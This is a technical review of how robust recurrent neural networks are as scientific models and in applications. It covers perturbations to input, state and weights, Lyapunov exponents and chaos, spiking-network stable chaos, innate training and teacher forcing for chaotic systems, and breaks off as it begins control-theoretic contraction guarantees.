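# The robustness of recurrent neural networks, as scientific models and in applications

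## Recurrent networks and the ways they can be perturbed

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries its activity forward to the next step. Its state is the list of its units' activities at a given moment. Because the next state depends on the present one, the response to an input can depend on what came before it. Engineers use recurrent networks to process speech, text and sensor readings, and to control machines. Neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits, in which neurons also act on one another in loops.

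A recurrent network computes each state from the previous one, so a small error in one state carries into later states, where it can die away, persist or grow. Loosely, a network is robust if small changes have no important effects. This definition doesn't specify which changes to consider, how to measure their effects, or which effects are important, so the same network can be robust under one interpretation and fragile under another.

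### The update and the readout

In discrete time, the rule that takes the network from one state to the next is

h(t+1) = f(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

where h(t) is the state at step t and x(t) is the input. The recurrent weights W set how strongly each unit acts on every other, the input weights U bring the input in, and the bias b is a constant offset. The function f acts on each unit separately. A common choice is tanh, which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error on example sequences. Once training ends, the same weights apply at every step.

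Models of neurons more often run in continuous time:

τ dh/dt = −h + f(W h + U x + b)

The time constant τ sets how slowly the units respond, and the −h term pulls their activity back towards zero. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) shows how the continuous and discrete forms are related. Euler's method approximates a continuous system by adding the rate of change times a short interval to the old state. If the interval equals τ, the old state cancels against the −h term, leaving the discrete update. If the interval is shorter, part of the old state remains after each step, which gives the "leaky" update h(t+1) = (1−α) h(t) + α f(…), where α is the interval divided by τ.

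Converting a network between continuous and discrete time can change whether it is stable. For example, a single unit with no input, a weight of −2, τ equal to 1 and no squeezing function obeys dh/dt = −3h in continuous time, so any disturbance dies out. An Euler step of length 1 turns this equation into h(t+1) = −2h(t), and any disturbance doubles in size at each step. A stability result for one form therefore needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

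The state is internal, and users and experimenters see only the output of the readout, usually a weighted sum of the unit activities, y(t) = C h(t) + c. An error in the state does immediate harm only if the readout weights C carry it to the output, but the recurrent weights can turn a harmless error into a harmful one a few steps later. In *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2026) studied networks that had to reproduce a number after a delay. They nudged each pattern of activity during the delay and calculated the effect on the final output. In networks that they had optimised to use little activity, the patterns that varied most were not the ones with the most influence on the output, so the size of a disturbance inside the network is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

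### Plain, gated, reservoir and state-space networks

The plain network uses the update above with nothing added. Information passes through W and f at every step, so over a long sequence it tends to fade or blow up, as do the error signals used in training.

Gated networks address this with gates, small extra calculations that output numbers between 0 and 1 to set how much of each stored value to keep and how much new information to add. The two standard designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which keeps a separate memory cell alongside its state, and the simpler gated recurrent unit (GRU). A GRU resembles the leaky update with a separate α for each unit, recomputed at every step. Because the gates depend on the input and the state, so does the rate at which an old error fades.

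In a reservoir, training leaves the recurrent weights W unchanged. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (Jalan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to connect the units at random, rescale W to a chosen spectral radius (the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues), run the data through the network, and fit only the readout weights C by a form of linear regression. To forecast, the reservoir receives its own output as input. This adds a second feedback loop through the readout and changes the effective recurrent weights from W to W + UC, where U is the matrix of input weights. A reservoir that was stable when driven by data may therefore not be stable when it runs on its own output.

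State-space models make the update linear in the state:

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

Here, by convention, the new state already includes the current input. The best-known examples are the Mamba language models. According to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), each incoming token (a word or piece of a word) determines a step size. A large step size nearly resets the state in favour of the new token, while a small one preserves the state and gives the token little weight. Successive versions of Mamba differ in A(t). *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) explains that each coordinate of the state decays at its own rate in Mamba-1, that a group of coordinates shares one rate in Mamba-2, and that Mamba-3 adds a rotation to the decay.

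Decay and rotation cannot enlarge an error, so if two copies of such a layer receive identical inputs, a difference between their states does not grow. But A(t) changes with the input, because the step size comes from the input. A bad token can therefore erase correct information from the state as well as add wrong information to it. Current systems use this kind of layer. *Mamba-3* (2026) reports strong results in language modelling, both for the model alone and in hybrids with other kinds of layer, and *MambAdapter* (2026) applies the same recurrence to speech and audio.

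### Where a perturbation enters

A perturbation is a change to the input, the state or the weights, judged against an otherwise identical run. For small changes, one line of calculus covers all three. Write δ for the difference between the two runs, and D(t) for the slopes of f at the present activity. Then, for the plain network,

δh(t+1) ≈ D(t) [ W δh(t) + U δx(t) + δW h(t) ]

The first term carries forward the error already in the state. Its matrix, D(t)W, is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. The second term is new error from the input. The third comes from errors in the recurrent weights. Unlike the others, it multiplies the state itself, so it recurs at every step while the network is active and is larger when the activity is larger.

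Input perturbations range from sensor noise to deliberate attacks. *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) tests four types: random noise added to the input, random noise that multiplies the input, "salt and pepper" noise that mimics defective pixels, and adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to do the most damage.

A recurrent network's initial state can be wrong, or the state can pick up process noise, a random disturbance at every moment of the run. For analog hardware, where physical components do the arithmetic, *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (Semenova, Porte and colleagues, 2019) also distinguishes noise that affects each unit independently from noise that many units share. A readout that averages over many units cancels much of the independent noise but none of the shared noise.

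In *Effects of Noise on Convergence and Generalization in Recurrent Networks*, Jim, Horne and Giles (1995) used weight noise as a training aid and distinguished eight kinds. The noise is either added to a weight or multiplied by it, either accumulates or does not, and is introduced either at each time step or once per input string. They also explained that methods from ordinary layered networks do not carry over directly because a recurrent network, unrolled in time, is a stack of layers with identical weights, so an error in one weight is repeated in every layer.

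Vincent-Lamarre, Lajoie and Thivierge (2016), in *Driving reservoir models with oscillations*, also distinguished global damage, such as slight random variation in all the connections, from local damage, such as the loss of a single neuron. In the reservoirs they studied, the two had markedly different effects even when their overall magnitude was similar.

### A network with one unit

The smallest recurrent network has one unit, no input and no squeezing function:

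h(t+1) = w h(t)

After t steps, the state is the starting value times w^t. If the starting value is wrong by 0.01, the error after 50 steps is about 0.00005 when w = 0.9, 0.01 when w = 1, and about 1.2 when w = 1.1.

The unit can also serve as a memory that holds the value 1 for 100 steps. If w is exactly 1, the value stays at 1. If w is 0.99, the unit holds 0.37 at the end, and if w is 1.01, it holds 2.7. This error of 0.01 in the weight does far more damage than an error of 0.01 in the state, which leaves the stored value permanently wrong by one per cent when w is exactly 1. To keep the value within five per cent over 100 steps, the weight has to be within about 0.0005 of 1, and holding it ten times as long requires ten times the precision.

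Tolerating state errors is therefore different from tolerating weight errors. With w = 0.9, the unit erases state errors and a slightly wrong weight does little harm, but only because the unit also erases any value stored in it. With w = 1, it keeps a stored value, neither corrects nor magnifies a state error, and is extremely sensitive to errors in its weight. Networks that store a continuous quantity in a continuous attractor, an unbroken set of resting states, face a many-unit version of this problem.

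With tanh restored, the update becomes h(t+1) = tanh(1.1 h(t)). An error of 0.01 around zero still grows at first, but the state then settles near 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the sign of the error. Near either value, state errors shrink by nearly a fifth at each step. Changing the weight from 1.1 to 1.11 moves the upper resting value only from about 0.50 to 0.52. The unit can therefore store one of two values robustly against errors in both the state and the weight, but it can no longer store anything in between. A single figure for sensitivity can mislead because the same weight magnifies errors in one region of the state space and shrinks them in another.

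### Average or worst case, once or always, soon or eventually

How robust the one-unit network appears also depends heavily on how robustness is measured. Suppose w = 0.9 and a disturbance of size s is added at every step. If the sign of each disturbance is random, the typical error in the state settles at about 2.3s. If an adversary picks the signs, every disturbance pushes the state in the same direction and the error grows to 10s.

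In larger networks, the direction of a perturbation also matters. In a hundred-unit network, for example, W might double a disturbance along one direction and shrink it to a tenth along the 99 perpendicular directions. A disturbance in a random direction would then typically shrink to less than a quarter of its size, while one in the worst direction would double. *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (2023) distinguishes these cases for controllers that meet unfamiliar conditions. Analyzing the effect of unfamiliar conditions requires considering all the directions a disturbance might take, rather than only the largest stretch, as when analyzing attacks.

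A recurrent network can recover from a single disturbance yet fail when the disturbance continues. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) examines networks that had learned to recognise strings obeying simple formal rules. Their states fell into tight clusters, and when the experimenters added noise to the starting state, the networks returned to the expected activity within a few steps, much as a tanh unit with two stable values does. Yet Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, proved that if Gaussian noise is added to the output of every unit at every step, there are many such languages that no recurrent network can recognise. The two results are compatible because Gaussian noise is occasionally very large, and over a long enough string it will eventually push the state out of its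 cluster.

The effect of noise on a recurrent network can depend on how long the network runs. In *Robust Learning of Recurrent Neural Networks in Presence of Exogenous Noise*, Amini, Liu and Motee (2021) measured this effect as the expected squared difference between the outputs of a noisy run and a clean one. For a plain network, they proved an upper bound on this difference that holds for runs of any length, provided that the spectral norm of the recurrent weight matrix W, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector in one step, is below 1. Above 1, their bound is still finite for any fixed number of steps, but it grows with the length of the run. They also argued that stability in the limit is not required, because networks usually run for a finite time, and that imposing it during training can make robustness worse.

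Long-run behavior matters less for a network that reads one sentence and stops than for one that monitors a machine for months, but much of the theory is about the long run. Lyapunov exponents are the long-run growth rates of small differences, and contraction guarantees that any two runs on the same input converge exponentially, however long the network runs.

### Two uses and two standards

Wu (2008), in *Stability analysis of gradient-based training algorithms of discrete-time recurrent neural network*, called recurrent networks a tool for "both theoretical modelling and practical applications", and said that both uses require understanding how robust the networks are. Modelling and applications require this for different reasons.

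A recurrent network used as a scientific model represents another system. *Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) lists gene regulation, the cell cycle and communities of microbes among the subjects. Neuroscientists usually train a network on a task that an animal performs in the laboratory, then study how the network solves it. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied sensorimotor control*, regard such networks as invaluable for testing hypotheses about movement and cognition. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write that researchers can also investigate why a brain works as it does by finding out which objectives and constraints produce networks that resemble it.

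Nobody expects the weights of such a model to match an animal's synapses one by one, so a conclusion drawn from it is useful only if it still holds after small changes to the model, such as slightly different weights, a different random start to training, or a little noise. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that networks trained on the same task end up with widely different weights but the same arrangement of fixed points, the states that the update leaves unchanged. On that evidence, a claim about the arrangement could carry over to a brain, unlike a claim about a particular weight. However, Qian and Pehlevan point out that ordinary training favours one kind of solution among the many that would perform a task, so agreement between trained networks may partly reflect how they were trained.

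When researchers use a recurrent network as a scientific model, their conclusions have to be robust, even if the network is not. A faithful model of a chaotic system should magnify small errors in its state, because the system itself does. Jalan and colleagues therefore count long-range forecasts of strongly chaotic systems among the tasks that remain hard for reservoirs, however good the fit.

A deployed network's output has to stay acceptable when a microphone is noisy, when someone tampers with the input, or when a chip stores each weight to only a few digits, but the network does not have to resemble a real system, as a scientific model does. Because its weights are known, an engineer can test or analyse that one network instead of a whole family. Its surroundings are less well known. Knight (2008), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks with Applications*, made this point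 about control systems, where safety matters and no one has a perfect description of the machine under control. The network's output moves the machine, and the machine's response becomes the network's next input, so Knight wanted guarantees that covered the network and the machine together.

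## Perturbing the state: Lyapunov exponents and chaos

In a network of many units, how fast an error grows depends on its direction and varies from step to step as the network's activity changes. Lyapunov exponents are long-run averages of this growth rate. If the activity stays bounded and at least one exponent is positive, the network is normally chaotic.

### Exponents from a product of Jacobians

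Suppose two copies of a network receive the same input but start from states that differ by a tiny amount δh(0). After t steps, the difference is approximately

δh(t) ≈ J(t) J(t−1) ⋯ J(1) δh(0)

where J(k) is the Jacobian at step k. Geometrically, the product turns a tiny ball of possible starting errors into an ellipsoid. If σᵢ(t) is the factor by which the ith axis of the ellipsoid has stretched, the ith Lyapunov exponent is

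λᵢ = lim (t→∞) (1/t) ln σᵢ(t)

A network with N units has N exponents, numbered from largest to smallest. As Clark (2026) explains in *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks*, almost any starting error has some component along the fastest-growing direction, so λ₁ eventually determines how quickly the two copies separate. Under mild conditions, Oseledets's theorem guarantees that the limits exist and are the same for all typical trajectories on an attractor.

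The exponents depend on the trajectory as well as the weights. The tanh unit with a weight of 1.1 has an exponent of ln 1.1, or about 0.095, if its state stays exactly at zero, but about −0.20 if its state settles near 0.5. Negative exponents are a weaker guarantee than contraction, because they describe only tiny differences around one trajectory.

A positive exponent limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the state. If λ₁ is 0.1 per step, an error of one millionth takes roughly 140 steps to grow to about 1. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely adds only about 70 steps to the forecast.

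Multiplying the Jacobians together on a computer soon fails. If the product doubles errors in one direction and halves them in another at every step, the ratio between the two exceeds the resolution of double-precision arithmetic after about 26 steps, and the shrinking direction is lost to rounding error. The standard method avoids this by carrying a set of perpendicular unit vectors along the trajectory. At each step, it multiplies the vectors by the current Jacobian and applies a QR decomposition, which splits the result into a new set of perpendicular unit vectors, Q, and a triangular matrix, R. The first diagonal entry of R is the factor by which the first vector stretched. The second is the stretch of the second vector after removing its overlap with the first, and so on. Averaging the logarithm of each diagonal entry over a long run gives the Lyapunov exponents, from largest to smallest.

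### Why training gradients vanish or explode

Gradient descent requires the derivative of the error at a late step with respect to each weight. Part of this derivative runs through early states. Changing a weight θ alters the state at step r, and the alteration then passes through every step up to t, where it affects the loss L(t). The contribution from step r is

[∂L(t)/∂h(t)] · J(t) J(t−1) ⋯ J(r+1) · [∂h(r)/∂θ]

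The middle factor is the same kind of product that defines the Lyapunov exponents. Over 200 steps, an exponent of −0.1 shrinks it to about two billionths, so the early step has almost no influence on training. An exponent of +0.1 grows it to nearly 500 million, so one early step can outweigh all the others.

Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, proved two theorems about this connection for plain networks, LSTMs, GRUs and piecewise-linear networks. If the network converges to a stable fixed point or a stable cycle, the influence of early states vanishes exponentially and the gradients stay bounded. If it has a chaotic attractor, the gradients diverge for almost every trajectory that converges to that attractor. Gates help a network hold information for longer, but they cannot keep its gradients bounded while it is chaotic.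 The second theorem matters more in practice because many engineers regard gates as the cure for exploding gradients.

An exponent near zero avoids both problems, at least along its own direction. Clark cites work in which pushing the exponents towards zero during training helped recurrent networks learn relationships between distant events.

### The onset of chaos in random networks

Much of the theory of chaos in recurrent networks starts from a model that Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers published in 1988. Its N units obey

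dh/dt = −h + W tanh(h)

with time measured in units of the time constant. Each weight is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance g²/N. Dividing by N keeps the total input to a unit at about the same size in small and large networks, so the single number g sets the strength of the coupling.

The silent state, with every unit at zero, is always a fixed point. Near it, tanh is nearly a straight line of slope 1, so an activity pattern with eigenvalue μ of W grows or shrinks at the rate Re(μ) − 1. When N is large, the eigenvalues spread evenly over a disk of radius g. If g is below 1, every rate is negative and the network returns to silence after a small disturbance. If g is above 1, some patterns grow until tanh limits them. In the limit of infinitely many units, the activity then never settles, and the largest Lyapunov exponent is positive.

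The 1988 analysis used mean-field theory, which replaces the combined input from the other units with a random signal whose statistics must match those of the activity the units produce. In *High-dimensional random dynamical systems*, Fournier and Urbani (2026) credit this work with founding the field. The theory describes the limit of large N, so a small network with g slightly above 1 can still settle into steady or periodic activity.

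For a discrete-time version with no leak, Clark gives a formula from earlier work that makes the transition easier to understand:

λ₁ = ln(g s)

Here s is the root-mean-square slope of tanh at the states the units visit. When the network is silent, s is 1, so the exponent is ln g and changes sign at g = 1. Strong activity pushes units towards the flat ends of tanh, which reduces s, so errors grow more slowly and the chaos is milder than if s stayed at 1.

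### How many directions are unstable

The largest exponent gives the speed at which errors grow but not the number of directions in which they do. One summary of the whole list is the Kaplan–Yorke dimension, an estimate of the dimension of the attractor. To compute it, add the exponents from the largest down and take the last point, j, at which the running total is still zero or more. Then

D = j + (λ₁ + … + λⱼ) / |λⱼ₊₁|

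For example, a three-unit system with exponents of 0.5, 0 and −2 has a dimension of 2 + 0.5/2, or 2.25. The sum of the positive exponents estimates the entropy rate, which is the rate at which watching the system reveals finer details of its starting state.

*Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (2020) computed the full list of Lyapunov exponents for the random network with the QR method. According to Clark, plots of the simulated exponents against their rank divided by N approach a common shape as the network grows. A network twice as large therefore has about twice as many unstable directions, a property physicists call extensive chaos. In the same simulations, the attractor's dimension was below about a tenth of N in continuous time, even with strong coupling.

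In October 2026, Clark derived the whole curve for large networks, a problem that the 1988 paper had left open. The derivation counts the exponents below a chosen value s. Multiplying every Jacobian by the same suitable factor lowers all the exponents by s, so every direction whose exponent was below s now shrinks. If the linearised system is then kicked once, only one response dies away in both the future and the past. It carries the shrinking part of the kick forwards in time and the growing part backwards, so only the shrinking part is present immediately after the kick. The matrix that converts the kick into the response at that moment is therefore a projection onto the shrinking directions, and its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the number of those directions. Repeating the count for different values of s gives the complete distribution of exponents.

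This identity is exact for a network of any size. To evaluate it for large N, Clark adds one neuron to the network and works out how it and the other neurons affect each other, which reduces the problem to equations for a single typical neuron. A small penalty on the size of the response keeps the solution unique, and Clark removes it at the end. Strictly, the count requires removing the penalty before letting N grow, but the calculation lets N grow first. Clark names this exchange of limits as the main assumption and leaves its justification to mathematicians.

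The order of limits matters in this problem. In Clark's first version of the derivation, which also involved the length of the run, removing the penalty before letting the run become infinitely long would have erased all information about the exponents. The evidence for the exchange of limits that Clark does assume is numerical. The theory closely matches simulations of networks with 4,096 units, and it reproduces two known results, the spectrum around silence and the largest exponent in the chaotic phase.

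Clark also disclosed extensive use of AI models. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, produced the first derivation after working alone for 100 minutes on a short prompt. Clark found that version "complicated and somewhat mysterious" and developed the clearer one with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude wrote all the code for solving the theory and simulating the networks. Comparing the theory with the simulations is therefore a less independent check, because Claude could have carried the same misunderstanding into both programs. However, earlier simulations by other researchers had already shown the proportional growth with N, so that result looks secure. The exact curve still lacks a proof.

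The number of positive exponents is smaller than the Kaplan–Yorke dimension, so in continuous time fewer than about a tenth of the directions are unstable. This offers little protection against random disturbances, because nearly all of them have some component along an unstable direction.

### When deleting one spike matters more than the exponents suggest

Lyapunov exponents describe infinitely small errors, which can be misleading for networks of spiking neurons because a spike either happens or does not. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) examined random networks of inhibitory leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, a simple model in which the voltage drifts until it reaches a threshold, triggers a spike and resets. All the exponents were negative. Yet changing a single spike made the network's state diverge exponentially from its original course, and within milliseconds the two runs no longer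 resembled each other in detail, though average firing rates barely changed. Researchers call this combination of negative exponents and sensitivity to single spikes stable chaos.

The tanh unit with two stable values has a negative Lyapunov exponent near either value, but a push across zero sends it to the other one. A network with stable chaos similarly has a vast number of narrow regions, called flux tubes, each surrounding one stable trajectory. An error fades if it stays inside the tube, but one that crosses into the next tube puts the network on a different trajectory, and neighbouring tubes separate exponentially.

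*Statistical mechanics of phase-space partitioning in large-scale spiking neuron circuits* (2017) traced the boundaries of the tubes to pairs of spikes that nearly coincide. If a disturbance makes an inhibitory spike arrive just before another neuron would have fired, instead of just after, that neuron's spike jumps to a later time. A disturbance below the critical size only shifts spike times smoothly and fades over roughly the membrane time constant (10 milliseconds in the example).

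The tubes also become narrower as networks grow. *Transient chaotic dimensionality expansion by recurrent networks* (2020) reports that the distance to a tube's boundary shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In a large enough network, even a tiny disturbance therefore crosses a boundary, and the stability indicated by the exponents has no practical value. Whether a network is stable then depends on whether one first takes the limit of small disturbances or the limit of large networks.

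The effect also depends on the neuron model. *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits* (2024) varied how abruptly a neuron's voltage rises at the start of a spike. Gentler onsets narrowed the tubes until, at a critical value, they vanished. Higher firing rates and more connections per neuron also narrowed them. A claim that cortical circuits are stable to small errors therefore depends on a detail of spike generation that many simplified models leave out. For any network with thresholds, it would be wise to test disturbances of a realistic size as well as compute the exponents.

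### Input can suppress chaos

An input can suppress chaos in a recurrent network without any change to the weights. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, drove a chaotic random network with an oscillating signal whose phase varied randomly across units. When the signal was weak, the network responded periodically but chaotic fluctuations remained. Above a critical signal strength, the chaos disappeared and the activity repeated with the same period as the input.

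The formula for λ₁ in the version without a leak suggests one reason. An input that pushes units towards the flat ends of tanh reduces s, and if g s falls below 1, errors shrink. The effect also depends on the input's frequency. Rajan and colleagues found that input at an intermediate frequency suppressed chaos most effectively, even though the network's spontaneous activity had most of its power at zero frequency. Fournier and Urbani found similar behaviour in a more abstract family of random systems, where a periodic drive synchronised the dynamics only for certain combinations of frequency and amplitude. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* notes that a strong enough constant input also suppresses chaos in a network of 2,000 units.

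Whether an input suppresses chaos can depend on the proportion of units that receive it. In *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023), when that proportion was below a critical value, even a greatly amplified signal did not suppress the chaos. The critical value depended only on how chaotic the network was without input. Many applications feed the input to a subset of units, so amplifying the signal may not suppress chaos in those networks.

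Shared inputs are also less effective at suppressing chaos. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) studied networks in which strong excitation and inhibition nearly cancel, and found that a signal common to all the neurons needed a larger amplitude than signals that differed between neurons. A slow, strong common signal worked by silencing the recurrent activity for part of each cycle, with episodes of chaos in between.

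A Lyapunov exponent measured without input can suggest fragility that disappears when the network receives input, and a network stabilised by its input can become fragile when that input stops. Anyone who computes exponents for a network in use should therefore drive it with the inputs it will receive.

### Training a trajectory to be stable

Training can stabilise a network even after the input has gone. Laje and Buonomano (2013), in *Robust timing and motor patterns by taming chaos in recurrent neural networks*, built a model that keeps time over several seconds and produces complex patterns. Their method, innate training, starts with a random network in its chaotic regime. The experimenter records the trajectory that a brief input sets off and uses it as the target for the recurrent units. Over repeated trials with added noise, a least-squares rule adjusts the recurrent weights so that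 the units return to this trajectory. BrainPy's notes on a reimplementation describe 20 or 30 such trials, followed by training of the readout.

The researchers call the result a dynamic attractor, a changing pattern of activity that the network returns to after a disturbance. Training removes the sensitivity to errors around the chosen trajectory, but other parts of the state space can remain chaotic.

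Goudar and Buonomano (2018), in *Encoding sensory and motor patterns as time-invariant trajectories in recurrent neural networks*, extended the method to a network that received a spoken digit as input and then drew it. They started with strong random coupling (g = 1.6) and trained the network to follow the same trajectory for every recording of a given digit. The training set had 90 recordings from three speakers. A separate image classifier correctly recognised 98.7 per cent of the drawings the network made from 410 new recordings, some of which came from two new speakers. When they trained only the readout and left the recurrent weights random, the classifier recognised 20 per cent of the drawings, compared with the 10 per cent expected from guessing.

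They also disturbed a trained network of 2,100 units with random pulses lasting 25 milliseconds. In one example, a strong pulse early in the drawing of a "3" briefly bent the line before the pen returned to its course. Accuracy fell gradually as the pulses became stronger. At every strength, the network tolerated a pulse better while it was receiving sound than while it was drawing, because the sound helped stabilize its activity.

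The network has to tell a "six" from an "eight", so it cannot erase every difference. After training, the trajectories for recordings of the same digit were closer together, while those for different digits remained far apart. The network's sensitivity had become selective, which could not be seen from a single λ₁.

Innate training does not remove all the effects of noise. Hardy, Goudar and colleagues (2018), in *A model of temporal scaling correctly predicts that motor timing improves*, trained networks to produce a series of taps. The taps remained recognisable under noise, but the spread in their timing grew roughly in proportion to the time elapsed. At the same elapsed time, the networks' timing was also more precise when the whole pattern ran faster. In a tapping task, 25 people showed the same effect. Networks trained by two other methods also showed it, so it is less likely to be a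 by-product of innate training.

### Robustness and flexibility in motor timing

A stable trajectory can be hard to change. In *Flexibility in motor timing constrains the topology and dynamics of pattern generator circuits*, Pehlevan, Ali and Ölveczky (2018) studied zebra finches, whose songs have precise, repeatable timing. They played an unpleasant burst of noise whenever a chosen segment of the song was too short or, in other sessions, too long. The birds changed the duration of the chosen segments by an average of 2.9 milliseconds a day, with no significant change elsewhere in the song.

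The researchers then asked whether recurrent networks could do the same. They trained networks of 500 units to mark out ten intervals of 50 milliseconds each. To measure flexibility, they calculated how much altering one interval through learning would change the others, which they called interference. If interference is zero, each interval can change independently.

In one type of network, feedback from the output to the recurrent units suppressed the chaos. Stronger feedback made the timing more resistant to 10-millisecond pulses, although most of the improvement came below a strength of about 1. Over the range of strengths tested, interference between intervals rose from roughly 20 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Strong feedback returned the network to nearly the same state at the start of every interval, so a weight change that lengthened one interval also lengthened the others.

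Networks with dynamic attractors were about as robust as the feedback networks at a strength of 1, but their average interference was lower, at about 12 per cent rather than 23 per cent. The interference occurred mainly in neighbouring intervals, where it was about 35 per cent and went in the opposite direction. If one interval became longer, the next tended to become shorter, as the activity returned to its original schedule. Only 14 of the 20 networks trained in this way were reliable enough to include.

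The trade-off depends on the design, since two designs with similar robustness differed by a factor of two in interference. Neither matched the birds, however. In simulated learning, a synfire chain, in which groups of neurons fire one after another with no loops, had interference of about 1 per cent, close to the 0.7 per cent that the researchers calculated for birdsong. But activity in the chain dies out if its connections become too weak, and connections that are too strong make neurons fire extra bursts, which disturb the later intervals.

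Changing a network's speed poses the same difficulty on a larger scale. Hardy and colleagues' tapping networks could run at only about 0.9 to 1.15 times their original speed when trained at one speed, but covered a fourfold range when trained at two. Robustness to noise did not give the networks this flexibility, so the researchers had to train for it separately.

### Does chaos prevent computation?

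Hardy and colleagues argue that chaos impairs computation because a chaotic network cannot reproduce its activity when there is noise. The untrained digit network supports this argument. Its drawings were poor largely because it had to generate them from its own chaotic activity after the sound had stopped.

Lajoie, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Encoding in Balanced Networks*, reached a different conclusion for networks with a continuing input. They simulated a network of 500 spiking neurons that had positive Lyapunov exponents, and gave each neuron its own fluctuating signal. Adding one spike quickly changed the activity of the whole network. But when they repeated the same input from random starting states, most spike events recurred reliably.

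They then trained a simple decoder to identify which of two inputs the network had received. In one test, only 10 per cent of the neurons received signals that differed between the two inputs. After training on 50 responses to each input, the decoder still classified about 90 per cent of new responses correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The input was similar in strength to the recurrent connections, so it was not simply overpowering them.

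The recurrent connections even made the responses more reliable. When random spikes at the same average rates replaced the signals between neurons, reliability fell. Neurons that responded consistently to the stimulus made other neurons more consistent too, which also spread information about the stimulus through the network. The chaos kept the responses within a small part of the state space, so different inputs could produce distinguishable activity.

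These experiments had favourable conditions, with no biological noise in the model apart from random starting states, and decoder training often failed when the response lasted less than 50 milliseconds. They still refute the general claim that chaos destroys information about the input. A more defensible claim is that chaos prevents a network from repeating a long, precise pattern without help. In the digit task, Goudar and Buonomano found evidence for both conclusions. A network trained only for the drawing phase reached 71 per cent, so its untrained response to sound already carried much of the information needed to identify the digit.

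Some networks may also be chaotic only for a while. Clark mentions looped models, which reason by repeatedly updating an internal state until it settles on an answer. Researchers have suggested that on harder problems the state becomes temporarily chaotic as it lingers near almost correct solutions. The Lyapunov exponents of the final resting state would be negative, so they would not show this chaotic period.

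### Networks that have to be chaotic

In dynamical systems reconstruction, researchers fit a network to measurements of a system, such as the weather or a brain, and then let the network run on its own, aiming to reproduce the system's long-run behaviour. If the system is chaotic, a network with only negative exponents fails, because it will settle into a steady state or a cycle.

Gradients then explode during training. Several designs prevent this by restricting the recurrent weights or by forcing the network towards a stable state. Mikhaeil and colleagues object that these restrictions also rule out chaos, so the network cannot reproduce a chaotic system. They propose leaving the network free to become chaotic and changing the training procedure instead.

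The remedy builds on teacher forcing, which replaces the network's state during training with a state inferred from the data. This cuts the product of Jacobians, so errors and gradients cannot keep growing. Replacing the state at every step is too often, because the network is then trained only on one-step predictions, and errors that build up over several steps are never penalised.

Sparse teacher forcing replaces the network's state with one inferred from the data once every τ steps. Mikhaeil and colleagues suggest using the data's Lyapunov exponent as a guide to choosing τ. With an exponent of 0.1 per step, forcing every 10 steps limits the typical growth of a small perturbation to a factor of about 2.7, while forcing every 100 steps allows a factor of about 22,000.

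*Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) concerns a gentler version, which mixes the two states at every step. If the measurements determine the whole state, the mixture is

(1−α) h + α ĥ

where ĥ is the state inferred from the data and α lies between 0 and 1. Each step then multiplies the error by an extra factor of 1−α. For an exponent of 0.1, an α of about 0.095 is enough to cancel the average growth, so the network still does most of the work. *Parallel-in-Time Training of Recurrent Neural Networks for Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2026) gives the procedure for the common case in which the measurements reveal only part of the state. There the mixing affects only the part that the readout can recover, and the network supplies the rest. After training, the forcing stops.

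*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) used sparse forcing to train networks on the Lorenz system, a standard chaotic model with three variables, and on other examples, and then looked for invariant manifolds in the trained networks. The networks' units are piecewise linear, which makes the dynamics easier to analyse. An invariant manifold is a surface that a trajectory never leaves once it reaches it. Some of these surfaces separate starting states that lead to different long-run behaviour, so locating them shows how large a disturbance must be to change the outcome, which Lyapunov exponents do not measure. *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) addresses the harder problem of reconstructing a new system from its data without further training.

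Teacher forcing leaves a mismatch between training and purpose. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) points out that researchers usually train on short predictions but want correct long-run behaviour, which accurate short predictions do not ensure in chaotic systems. Training on long runs would target that behaviour directly, but exploding gradients make such training unstable. Two networks with equally small prediction errors over a few steps can differ in whether they are chaotic, and finding out takes a long run without forcing. Researchers therefore judge a reconstruction by its Lyapunov exponents, time averages and attractor shape, as well as its short-term forecasts.

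## Bounded response to inputs: contraction, stability and gain

Someone who relies on a network to run a pump needs a stronger guarantee than negative Lyapunov exponents provide, one that also covers larger errors and untested inputs. Control theory offers several such guarantees, which differ in whether they compare two runs of the network or describe a single run, and in whether they limit the state or the output.

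### Five properties and how they are related

For contraction, the exponential convergence of any two runs on the same input, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, give the condition

|h(t) − h′(t)| ≤ K αᵗ |h(0) − h′(0)|

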